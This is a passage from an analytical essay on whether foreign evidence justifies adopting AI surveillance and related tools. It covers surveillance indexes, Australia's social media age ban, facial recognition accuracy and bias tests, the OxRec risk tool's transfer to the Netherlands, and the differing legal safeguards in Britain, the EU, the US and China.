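Most of the evidence in Feldstein's index dates from 2017 to 2019, so it is now a historical source, but it is still a good example of what goes into such a count. It covers three kinds of technology: "smart city" platforms in 56 countries, facial recognition in 64 and "smart policing" in 52. A minister who cited the index's total of 75 countries in support of facial recognition would overstate the number using it by 11.

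Feldstein's index records only whether there was documented evidence of AI surveillance in a country, because too little was known to score countries fairly. It does not distinguish lawful from unlawful surveillance, or heavy from light use, so a state that tracks an ethnic minority and a state with one city's pilot project would each add one to the total. An entry in the index seems at best to partly meet the first of Posner and Sunstein's conditions and none of the others, and it does not show whether the country was satisfied with what it bought.

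The other 101 countries did not all decide against adoption, either. Feldstein left out eight, including Hungary and Peru, because the evidence was too thin. Governments also hide their capabilities, and the research team was one full-time researcher and some volunteers, so the index may have missed some systems. Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa appeared in the index. Feldstein attributes this mostly to technological underdevelopment, and a country that can't yet run a system has not rejected it. It would be wrong to treat these absences like the five refusals in the invented example, each of which was a considered judgement.

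Feldstein found that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. He warns that these figures are weak evidence about abuse, which depends more on the quality of a country's government, so a minister in a democracy can take little reassurance from them. Some of the gap may also come from the way he collected the data, since open countries have more press reports and public contracts for a researcher to find.

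Newer lists have similar weaknesses. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) covers 8,368 entries from public lists of government AI systems across 72 countries. Of the entries that stated a stage, only 49.5% described systems in operation, while 26.9% were in development, 16.6% were pilots and 6.5% had been retired. Counting all these entries as systems in use would roughly double the true number.

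The total also depends on who compiled the list. The Dutch national register had 1,507 entries, and a Europe-wide inventory, Public Sector Tech Watch, had 168 for the Netherlands. Das and Guha could match only nine between them. For the UK, lists of 133 and 135 entries shared six confirmed matches. Some matches may have been missed because names and languages differed, but the two kinds of list seem to describe largely different sets of systems.

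### Telling copying from coincidence

Das and Guha also asked whether governments had borrowed the design of their registers from each other. They recorded which of 23 kinds of information each register had fields for, such as the responsible organisation or the legal basis, and scored the overlap between each pair of registers from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). If governments were copying the models in circulation at the time, registers that began within two years of each other should be more alike than the rest. Their average score was only slightly higher, at 0.540 against 0.504. When Das and Guha shuffled the start dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared in about 18% of cases, so chance could easily explain it.

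Governments may still have copied each other's registers. The test covered only 120 pairs, so it could have missed a weak tendency, and a government can copy an old register as easily as a new one. The two most similar registers were Chile's and Colombia's (0.85), which looks like borrowing within a region, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's register and the European inventory (0.83). Governments that have never been in contact may produce similar forms because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system.

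According to Das and Guha, a researcher who wants to identify how a design spread needs evidence of a relationship between the adopters, such as a template that one took from another, technical assistance, shared professional networks, or a record of why policymakers chose the design. For facial recognition, such evidence would include a tender that reuses another force's specifications, a foreign adviser on the contract, or minutes that explain why a force chose its match threshold. Most of this evidence is in procurement files and may be available on request, so an adopting country could often find out how independent its examples are.

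The order in which countries decide also matters. Faveri and Bhasin found that 49 countries had published national AI strategies by the end of 2020, and 95 by the end of 2025. They suggest that countries have a shrinking opportunity to solve problems independently. If they are right, the latest strategies add much less evidence than the early ones did, even though each raises the count by one.

### Australia's age limit and its imitators

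Social media age limits are a useful test case because they spread quickly and one government said it modeled its limit on Australia's ban for under-16s, which began in December 2025.

On 15 June 2026 Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, announced a British ban on social media for under-16s and told the House of Commons, "We plan to use the same model as Australia" (Hansard, *Social Media Ban for Under-16s*, 2026). She planned to hold a vote on the regulations by the end of the year and bring the ban into force in early 2027. Her statement is the kind of evidence that Das and Guha ask for, a policymaker's own account of a design decision. It also means that Britain's adoption is not independent evidence in favour of the Australian design.

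Other cases are harder to classify. *UK announces social media ban for under-16s* (Ford, 2026) described Britain as following both Australia and Indonesia, but that was the journalist's description, not a minister's. New Zealand announced plans for a similar ban in August. Its prime minister said that one in three children aged 13 to 17 spends at least five hours a day on social media (The Irish Times, *New Zealand plans to ban under-16s from social media platforms*, 2026). That is domestic evidence of a problem, but New Zealand could have either copied the remedy or arrived at it separately.

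Kendall told the Commons that many Australian children get around the ban, which she called inevitable. She said Britain would respond with more effective age checks, which she had asked the regulator, Ofcom, to propose. When the opposition's spokeswoman asked what she had learned from the failures in Australia, Kendall again said Ofcom would "come up with something that will work". So the government had chosen the ban before it knew how to enforce it.

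On 26 June, Tuoi Tre News' *Australia considers tougher enforcement of social media ban for teens* (2026) reported a new study which found that the ban had had little impact on teenagers' use in its first six months. Kaye's *Australia vows to bullet-proof ban on social media for under-16s* (2026) described a steady stream of such evidence. Eleven days after Britain announced that it would use the Australian model, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he would strengthen the law. Observers saw this as a response to evidence that the ban had failed, according to AsiaOne's *Australia plans to strengthen laws banning children from social media* (2026).

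Australia did have one large set of results before its ban began, from a government-funded trial that reported in 2025. The trial tested how well products could verify, estimate or infer a person's age, and how they handled matters such as privacy. Because it finished before platforms had to enforce the ban, it could not measure how many children would stay off social media. A child can get around the ban by borrowing an older sibling's account, even if the software estimates ages perfectly. A government can therefore cite the trial as evidence that age checks can be built, but not that the ban works.

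Britain did have information of its own. Its consultation drew more than 116,000 replies, and nine in ten of the parents who replied wanted a ban, compared with three quarters of parents in a representative survey. The UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) gives the higher figure in its summary. Both figures measure whether parents want a ban, not whether one works. The opposition's spokeswoman said that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had personally opposed the ban six months earlier, and linked his change of mind to a by-election. If she was right, Britain's decision is some evidence about British voters but very little about social media.

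Big Brother Watch (2026), a British privacy group, accused the government of copying Australia's failures. That is a little unfair, since the government had noticed the main failure, was trying to correct it, and had added restrictions on livestreaming and on contact with strangers. Kendall also argued that the ban was as much about changing social norms for future generations as about today's children. That is a reasonable aim, but six months of Australian data provide almost no evidence about whether a ban can achieve it.

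According to Bourke's *Keir Starmer embraces radical under-16s social media ban*, Starmer said that other countries would look to the UK as the model to follow. That month, Gulf News was already running a headline that offered a list of "every country doing the same" (Husain (2026), *The UK has just banned social media for under-16s*). A minister elsewhere could soon point to Australia, Indonesia, the UK and New Zealand as four governments that had reached the same conclusion. But at least one of the four took its design from another, and the list leaves out governments that considered a ban and decided against it.

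## If a system works in one country, will it work in another?

Liz Kendall expected Australia's age limit to work better in Britain because Ofcom would propose stronger age checks. She correctly assumed that a policy's results depend on more than the policy itself, a point most appeals to foreign success leave out. Researchers use the term external validity for the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. A finding can be accurate in the country where it was made and still be a poor guide to results elsewhere.

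### The premises behind "it works there"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie examined this inference in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*. Spelled out for a police system, the argument needs three premises:

1. The system helped to cause the result in the origin country.
2. The system can play the same causal role in the adopting country, which means that it can bring about the result in the same way.
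3. The adopting country has all the support factors, the local conditions that the system needs to have its effect, in at least some of the places where police would use it.

Cartwright's article *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) argues that a well-established result in one place is evidence about another place only if there is also evidence for the second and third premises.

"It works there" is only the first premise. Officials may skip the second because the vendor sells the same software everywhere, which makes it seem obvious. They probably leave the third unstated most often, because support factors are easier to overlook. These were already in place in the origin country, so nobody had to buy them or list them in an evaluation. *Making your policy work for you*, an account of one of Cartwright's talks, describes enthusiastic policy developers who see a success in one location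 and infer that the policy must produce it more widely.

Hardie (2012) applied the idea to CCTV. If cameras cut crime by helping police catch people, there must be enough officers nearby to make an arrest likely. If cameras work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage. So policymakers need to know how the cameras cut crime in the first town before they can say which support factors another town needs.

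Live facial recognition depends on a longer chain of events. The police must have a usable photograph of the wanted person, who must then walk past the camera with their face visible. The software must give a high enough score to trigger an alert, an officer must be close enough to act on it, and the arrest must lead to something worthwhile, such as a conviction or a prevented crime. A city that buys London's software gets only the scoring step. London's officers wait near the camera, but in a large network of fixed cameras, many alerts would come from streets with no officer in sight. This is one reason London's arrest figures cannot predict such a network's results.

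Even if all three premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the system will help in some cases. It may help less often than it did in the origin country, or do more harm. An official needs numbers from both countries to estimate the size of the effect.

### Predicting a result from local conditions

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a result from one population allows a prediction about another. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If it affects people of the same age in the same way in both cities, they can use this formula:

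P\*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for probabilities in New York. The term do(x) means that somebody gave people the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of observing who chose it. The formula multiplies the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the answers.

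The same calculation applies to facial recognition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system is correct 99% of the time on good images and 60% of the time on poor ones. In the origin country, 95% of images are good, so the system is correct 97% of the time overall (0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60). In the adopting country, the cameras are older and the streets darker, so only 30% of images are good and the same software is correct 72% of the time. The 97% figure is true for the origin country, but an official who used it to predict accuracy in the adopting country would be wrong by 25 percentage points. Anyone who hears a single accuracy figure, like the 99% in Ireland's debate, should ask what images it came from.

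The formula is valid only if the result for each type of case is the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim warn against assuming this. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language skills instead of age, and that these skills tend to improve with age but don't affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker will usually be younger than an Angeleno with the same skills, and will respond differently. Weighting by skill would then give the wrong answer. "Image quality" could mislead in the same way. If "poor" means slightly blurred in one country and half-hidden by an umbrella in the other, the 60% will not carry over.

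The system may also change the mix of good and poor images. People who expect facial recognition may cover their faces, and London police fined a man for doing so during one of their tests (The Register, 2019). The accuracy estimate should then be weighted by the shares of good and poor images after the cameras go up, which nobody can measure in advance. If the share of good images in the invented origin country fell from 95% to 80%, accuracy would fall from 97% to 91%.

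Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that researchers prefer listing "threats" to external validity to stating the assumptions that would justify carrying a result across, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. The complaint also fairly applies to critics of surveillance who say "We are not London." That is true of every other city, and it becomes an objection only when someone names a difference that would change the result. Anyone who thinks every relevant mechanism differs is in effect rejecting all foreign evidence, including evidence of failures.

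The formula is also practical because the only information it requires from the adopting country is its mix of cases. A police force could find this out before buying anything by grading a sample of images from its existing cameras.

### What the London tests measured

London has probably produced more published evidence on live facial recognition than any other city, and its earliest figures differ greatly from its latest. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six of the force's ten trials, between June 2018 and February 2019. Davies (2019) reported that the system suggested 42 matches, of which they could say with "absolute confidence" that eight were correct. News stories claimed that 81% of the people flagged were innocent, which overstates the finding because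 an unconfirmed match is not necessarily wrong. The police, who had commissioned the study, attacked its findings, according to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019).

These results are now out of date because the software has changed. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports tests of a later version of NEC's NeoFace software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In July and August 2022, the laboratory sent 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, through the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. It saved the video and later ran the software on it, using watchlists that contained the volunteers' photographs.

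At a match threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who walked past. For people who were not on the watchlist, the false positive rate was about 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images and 1 in 60,000 with 1,000, because a face is less likely to resemble someone on a shorter list. An earlier version had recognised about 72% of people, with a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 on lists of 2,000 to 4,000.

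Small changes in the threshold had a large effect on false positives. At 0.64 nobody had a false positive, even against a watchlist of 178,000 images. At 0.60 seven volunteers did. At 0.58 and below, significantly more Black volunteers than white or Asian ones had false positives. Mansfield recommended using 0.6 or above where possible. Recognition rates at 0.6 did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but they did by age. The system recognised 83% of people under 20 and 90% of older people. But most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day, and shorter people are easily hidden in a crowd, so the gap partly reflects crowding.

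Conditions mattered about as much as demographics. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) later tested another company's software on the same recordings. The software recognised 84% of volunteers on Oxford Street on one day and 93% at Piccadilly Circus, less than a mile away, on another. Every recording day was bright and sunny, and the laboratory had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. These tests barely covered the mix of conditions in a city with dark winters, monsoon rain or widespread mask-wearing.

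Even within London, the laboratory and street figures do not match closely. At the laboratory's rate of 1 in 6,000, scanning 3.3 million faces should produce about 550 false positives, but the Metropolitan Police counted ten in 2024–25. The laboratory's estimate was bound to be rough because it rested on the few volunteers who had false positives and was scaled down from a much larger watchlist. The laboratory and the police may also count passing faces differently. The street figure makes the technology look better, but a gap of around fifty times is a reason for caution about applying either figure to another country.

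The share of alerts that are correct transfers even less well from one place to another, because it depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera that performs exactly as it did in the laboratory with a watchlist of 10,000. The system will produce about 17 false positives. If 100 of the passers-by are on the watchlist, it will find 89 of them, and 84% of its alerts will be correct. If only five are, it will find four or five, and about 21% of its alerts will be correct. A police force using the same system in a quiet town should therefore expect a smaller share of correct alerts than in London.

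### The same country with different software

In Britain, one police force relied on a threshold taken from tests of a different system. Essex Police said it would set its match threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives even across ethnic groups. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from tests of NeoFace, while Essex used Corsight's Apollo 4, Biometric Update reported. Corsight's software scores faces on a different scale. When the laboratory tested it in 2026, it used a threshold of 55 and found no significant differences between ethnic groups, though the differences were significant at 50. If Essex treated 0.6 as 60, its setting would have been cautious, but only by luck, because the NeoFace tests could not have shown that.

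Retrospective searches offer a sharper example. On the laboratory's test photographs, NeoFace put the right person at the top of the list every time. Forces searching the Police National Database used a different algorithm, Cognitec's FaceVACS, and in December 2025 the Home Office published a test of it, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). With no threshold, it did nearly as well as NeoFace, placing the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The trouble appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, where the software ought to return nobody. At a threshold of 0.8, this is how often it wrongly returned someone:

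| Person in the searched image | Searches with a false positive |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives but found only about 92% of the people who were in the database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs ordered a stricter setting to reduce the bias, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it said showed no statistically significant bias.

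We can apply Pearl and Bareinboim's formula to these real measurements. If 80% of the searched images show white people, 10% Asian people and 10% Black people, about 1.0% of searches for people who are not in the database will produce a false positive at a threshold of 0.8. If 95% show Asian people and the rest white people, as might happen in an Asian city, the figure is 3.8%. A police chief there who relied on the overall British rate would underestimate the false positive rate by a factor of almost four.

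Even 3.8% could be badly wrong, because the software may perform differently on Asian people in the adopting country than it did on the Asian volunteers. There were only 98 of them, in a category that includes people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese backgrounds. The laboratory also used a balanced database, with about 60,000 images each of white, Black and Asian people, and it notes that the make-up of a database can affect the false positive rate. A database made up almost entirely of one group might contain more lookalikes for each person searched. The laboratory didn't test the officers who check the results, either. They may catch many of the errors, but officers in another country may have different training.

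### Cameras and crime

Raymond Siu, Hong Kong's former police commissioner, said that cameras had been proven highly effective in other countries. The best test of this claim is *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), a review of 40 years of evaluations. Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention commissioned the research, which is close to what Rose meant by lesson-drawing. The researchers pooled 76 studies and found that video surveillance reduced crime by an average of 13%, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018). This is a real effect, but "highly effective" overstates it.

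However, 13% is an average, and the effect varied with setting and context, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. It was largest and most consistent in car parks, and also significant in residential areas. Cameras worked better when someone was actively watching them and when the police or council combined them with other measures. A minister who cites the average could easily leave these support factors out of the budget.

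The results also differed by country, but perhaps not because of nationality. In an earlier review, published in 2009, two of the same researchers, Brandon Welsh and David Farrington, found that British schemes did better than schemes in the United States and elsewhere. They attributed most of the difference to car parks, where British schemes had been particularly successful. The type of place matters here as age did in the Los Angeles example. An official who cites British results to defend cameras in a city centre would be partly citing results from car parks. And since the evidence is about video surveillance in general, it does not show how much facial recognition would add to ordinary cameras.

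### A Swedish score in the Dutch probation service

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, or OxRec, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend, using facts such as age, sex, previous convictions and drug use. Its developers fitted the formula to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018 for its reports to prosecutors and judges. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether such a formula is AI, which is debatable because it rests on a statistical method from the 1970s. The Dutch justice inspectorate thinks it counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

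The Dutch had OxRec tested locally instead of relying only on the Swedish results. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested it on 9,072 people leaving Dutch prisons and 6,329 on probation. The developers ran this test themselves, for the probation service. They measured ranking and calibration, which are easy to confuse. Ranking is whether people who reoffend get higher scores than people who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A tool is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that about 20 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% reoffend.

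The formula ranked prisoners somewhat less accurately in the Netherlands, and its calibration was clearly off. Fewer Dutch prisoners reoffended than Swedish ones, so the original formula predicted far too much reoffending. The developers corrected this by lowering the scores. Researchers have since tested OxRec on 970 people released from prison in Tajikistan (*Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2022) and 1,770 in England (*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

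| Released prisoners in | AUC for violent reoffending | Reoffended within one year | Reoffended within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.74 (one year), 0.76 (two years) | 12% | 21% |
| Netherlands | 0.68 (two years) | – | 16% |
| Tajikistan | 0.70 (one year) | 15% | – |
| England | 0.71 (both) | 31% | 43% |

In Tajikistan the original formula predicted too little reoffending. The researchers also had to recalculate the weight for time spent in prison, and they thought this might be because a mass amnesty had freed many people early. OxRec's ranking of people by risk was fairly stable in all four countries, but its risk estimates needed local correction.

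A tool can also rank people well without being useful. Among Dutch prisoners whom the corrected tool rated at 30% risk or more, 27% went on to reoffend violently, which is good calibration. But this group included only 12% of all the prisoners who reoffended violently.

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a critical report on the probation service's algorithms. Some of its criticisms concern the transfer from Sweden. Of the 13 variables, 11 had different definitions from the Swedish ones. In Sweden, for instance, having a job meant paid work for at least four hours a month, whereas the Dutch version also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. The service had dropped immigrant background as a variable, but it did this by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for immigrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had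 been immigrants. It treated everyone as having no severe mental disorder, even people who had one. It also used the formula, which had been fitted to prisoners, on suspects who had not been convicted.

Other faults had nothing to do with Sweden and could have happened with a home-grown tool. The service's software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since 2018, and it had the wrong weight for drug problems. The 2019 study could not have found these mistakes because it tested the formula, not the software that probation officers later used.

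To estimate the faults' combined effect, the inspectorate ran the calculation with and without them for every possible combination of answers. The risk category for general reoffending was wrong for about 21% of combinations, and usually too low. For violent reoffending it was wrong for about 6%. The share of real people affected could be higher or lower. In the government's reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid conceded that nobody can now establish whether probation officers would have given different advice. The service paused OxRec on the day the report came out and intends to bring it back after repairs.

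The inspectorate and the developers disagree about how much the tool needed adjusting. Fazel and colleagues thought that new weights were unnecessary, because predictions matched outcomes after the correction. The inspectorate says that the service should have retrained the tool on Dutch data, since changing one variable affects the proper weight of all the others. But Fazel and colleagues had also blamed some of the lost accuracy on the loose definitions their test had to use, and had advised using more precise ones in practice. So the service relied on the study's approval without meeting one of its conditions, which is a subtler mistake than copying a foreign tool without any checks.

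### Which results carry over

Defenders of a deployment can fairly reply that some findings hold across borders, and the evidence above supports this for several kinds of result. They can also fairly say that requiring a full domestic trial of everything would make it pointless to learn from other countries.

Comparisons tend to carry over better than absolute levels. OxRec ranked people about equally well in the Netherlands, Tajikistan and England, though their reoffending rates differed. Likewise, raising the match threshold reduced false positives in all three of the laboratory's tests, though the right threshold differed for each product. Policymakers can therefore safely conclude from London that a stricter setting will cause fewer false alarms and miss more people, but not that 0.6 is the right threshold for their own system.

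Results also carry over better when they depend on few local conditions. Test results for software that matches clear, frontal photographs probably hold wherever the photographs and the people are similar. Crime reduction is much harder to reproduce elsewhere because it depends on policing, courts and how offenders react. Results from trials of AI in breast screening may carry over better than arrest figures, although screening routines also differ between countries.

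Confidence should also grow when a result appears in many different settings. The finding that CCTV works in car parks is better supported than a finding from a single city would be, because it draws on evaluations from many places.

Foreign evidence can also be a warning. It takes less support to generalize from a failure than from a success, because a system needs every support factor to succeed, but one defect can be enough to make it fail. Any police force that uses the same version of FaceVACS at a threshold of 0.8 has good reason to expect false positive rates to differ between ethnic groups until its own tests show otherwise. Some failures don't carry over, though, and the swapped formulas in the Dutch software are no reason to distrust OxRec in England.

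When a result does not carry over from another country, testing the system locally may cost less than officials assume. The National Physical Laboratory recorded volunteers during five deployments in one summer and has since used the recordings to test products from two other companies. A country considering such a system could make one similar set of recordings on its own streets, in its own weather and with its own population, then test every vendor's software on it before signing a contract.

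## Do the cited systems operate under the same legal safeguards?

A local test can show how accurate a system would be in the adopting country, but the law determines who may switch it on, whom police may look for, and what someone can do after a wrongful stop. Two systems with the same name can operate under very different laws. British police scan shopping streets from vans to find wanted people. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives almost the same practice (mobile police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall) as an example of what the European Union's AI Act bans. A German minister who cited London would be using a lawful British practice to defend something that German police normally could not do.

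Legal safeguards affect a system's results as well as people's rights. A police force that may look only for people suspected of serious crimes will make different arrests from one that may look for anyone. Safeguards may also be why the origin country's courts and public accept the system. A government that adopts the system without them risks what Dolowitz and Marsh call incomplete transfer.

### The Bridges case

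Much of the British law on live facial recognition comes from one case about a police trial. South Wales Police deployed the technology about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces against watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras during two deployments but was not on a watchlist. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, according to the court's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

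Bridges relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority may interfere with this right only if it acts "in accordance with the law" and proportionately. The first condition requires published rules clear enough to stop officials from acting on a whim. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that officers had too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category was people "where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police.

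A better local policy could have fixed both problems. The judges accepted that a force's published policy can count as law for this purpose, and did not decide whether the rules should be national or local. They also thought it crucial that the system deleted unmatched faces almost instantly, before anyone saw them, and hoped that future rules would require this rather than just describe it.

The force's data protection impact assessment was also deficient, because the force had assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8. But Bridges lost on proportionality, because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. An official abroad could therefore truthfully say that a British court found live facial recognition proportionate, without mentioning that the court also found the same deployments unlawful.

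### The duty to check for bias

Bridges also won under the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of bias, but the force still lost because the duty requires public bodies to inform themselves before and during a policy, whatever they find.

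The force had offered several defences, and the judges' replies would apply to many borrowed systems:

- An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were wrong. About 98% of the people in each group were white, and he saw no sign of bias. The judges pointed out that he knew nothing about the people who had passed without causing an alert, so he could not compare error rates.
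- The vendor, a subsidiary of NEC, said that it had trained the software on a balanced mix of faces but kept the details confidential. The judges found the secrecy understandable, but said it did not relieve the force of its duty, which no public body can delegate.
- Officers checked every match before acting. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces.
- The deployments were only a trial. The judges thought it was, if anything, more important to gather this information before or during a trial.

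The officer in the first reply could not count the people who passed the cameras because the system deleted their faces, so a privacy safeguard prevented a check for bias. The National Physical Laboratory later tested for bias by sending volunteers past the cameras.

The judges criticised South Wales Police for not checking for bias "either directly or by way of independent verification", so a force may rely on someone else's test, but that test has to cover the software the force uses. Essex Police took its match threshold from tests of another company's product and later halted live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks, Computer Weekly reported. A foreign force that cites South Wales or London but accepts its vendor's assurances has adopted the technology without the duty to check it for bias.

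### How the EU's rules differ

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it where strictly necessary to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The suspected offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years and be on a list in the Act that includes murder, rape and armed robbery but not shoplifting, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

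Even within these exceptions, a judge or an independent administrative authority must approve the use. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

The exceptions are also optional for member states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and a state that uses them needs its own law. (Ireland is bound by these rules only in part.) So an official who says "Europe allows it" has not shown that any particular European country does.

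A different part of the Act covers retrospective searches. Police searching recorded footage for a suspect or a convicted person must request approval from a judge or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They may not search in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

| | England and Wales, live | EU, live | EU, retrospective |
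|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No specific statute; common law, data protection, equality and human rights law, and force policies | AI Act, Article 5, plus a national law permitting the use | AI Act, Article 26, plus national law, which may be stricter |
| Who authorises | A superintendent, or an inspector if urgent | A judge or independent authority | A judge or administrative authority, except for the first identification of a suspect |
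| Offences | No list in statute | Listed serious offences, or specified threats | Any specific offence |
| Whom police may look for | People in the categories set by force policy | A specific suspect, victim or missing person | A suspect, a convicted person or a specific missing person |
| Oversight | Several regulators; the data protection regulator can fine | Data protection and market surveillance authorities, which police must notify of each use | The same authorities, which receive annual reports |
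| Deletion | At once if there is no match | All data from the use, if the authority refuses approval | Data linked to the search, if the authority refuses approval |
| Notice and remedy | Public notice except in urgent cases; complaints and court claims | General notice under data protection law; complaints and court claims | General notice under data protection law; complaints and court claims |
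| Accuracy tests | Reasonable steps to check for bias; independent tests of software that the Home Office funds | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no fixed figure | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no fixed figure |

Legal safeguards in Britain and the EU differ widely for live use but less for retrospective use. Under Article 26, police need no approval for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. That seems to describe the ordinary British search, in which an officer tries to identify a face caught on camera. A policymaker who cites the EU's 48-hour rule as a model may therefore be citing a rule that doesn't apply to the searches police make most often.

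The European Union has also delayed its rules for retrospective searches. In July 2026 its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment deferred the dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, and Article 26 is one of the rules for those systems. The ban on live use already applies, as does an older EU directive that allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

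### Boston, Detroit and China

The United States has no federal statute on police facial recognition, so the rules can differ from city to city. A 2020 Boston ordinance bars city officials, including police, from using the technology or asking anyone else to use it for them. Detroit's police use it under a policy that a civilian board approved in 2019. That policy forbids live use and limits searches of still images to violent crimes and home invasions.

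Detroit's police have since accepted further limits to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom officers arrested for shoplifting in 2020 after a false face match. Under the June 2024 settlement, police may not arrest someone because of a face match alone, or because of a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

China's national measures on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. They require visible signs where cameras in public places use the technology, as well as an impact assessment, and they prohibit storing face data longer than necessary. They also generally bar private businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would do.

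| | Boston | Detroit | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | City ordinance, 2020 | Police policy, 2019, and a court settlement, 2024 | National measures, in force since June 2025 |
| Live use by police | Banned | Banned | Allowed in public places where necessary for public security |
| Retrospective searches | Banned, though police may use a match that another agency made unprompted | Still images, for violent crimes and home invasions | No list of offences |
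| Who can enforce the rules | Courts | A civilian board and, for the settlement, a federal court | Internet regulators and the police |

China's rules require notice, necessity and an impact assessment, while Britain has no statute that sets rules this specific for businesses. An official who compares laws by counting safeguards could therefore rate China's rules quite highly, but would miss that they do not require police to get approval from an outside body and that the police ministry was one of the two agencies that issued them.

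Saying that the United States uses live facial recognition is also too vague to justify deploying it, since Boston and Detroit both ban their police from using it.

### Britain's own rules are changing

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, claimed for years that Britain already had a "comprehensive" legal framework, according to Computer Weekly. In December 2025, its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* still maintained that police could lawfully use the technology, but called the law a "patchwork" and said that use "at significantly greater scale" needed a more specific framework. A resident of Croydon, in south London, would have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and the local force's own documents to understand the rules for the cameras on the high street.

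The government announced more money for live facial recognition in January 2026, before the consultation had closed. Committing money this early is a sign that foreign examples are being used to justify a decision already made, although this consultation was about the rules, and the government had never offered to reconsider the technology itself.

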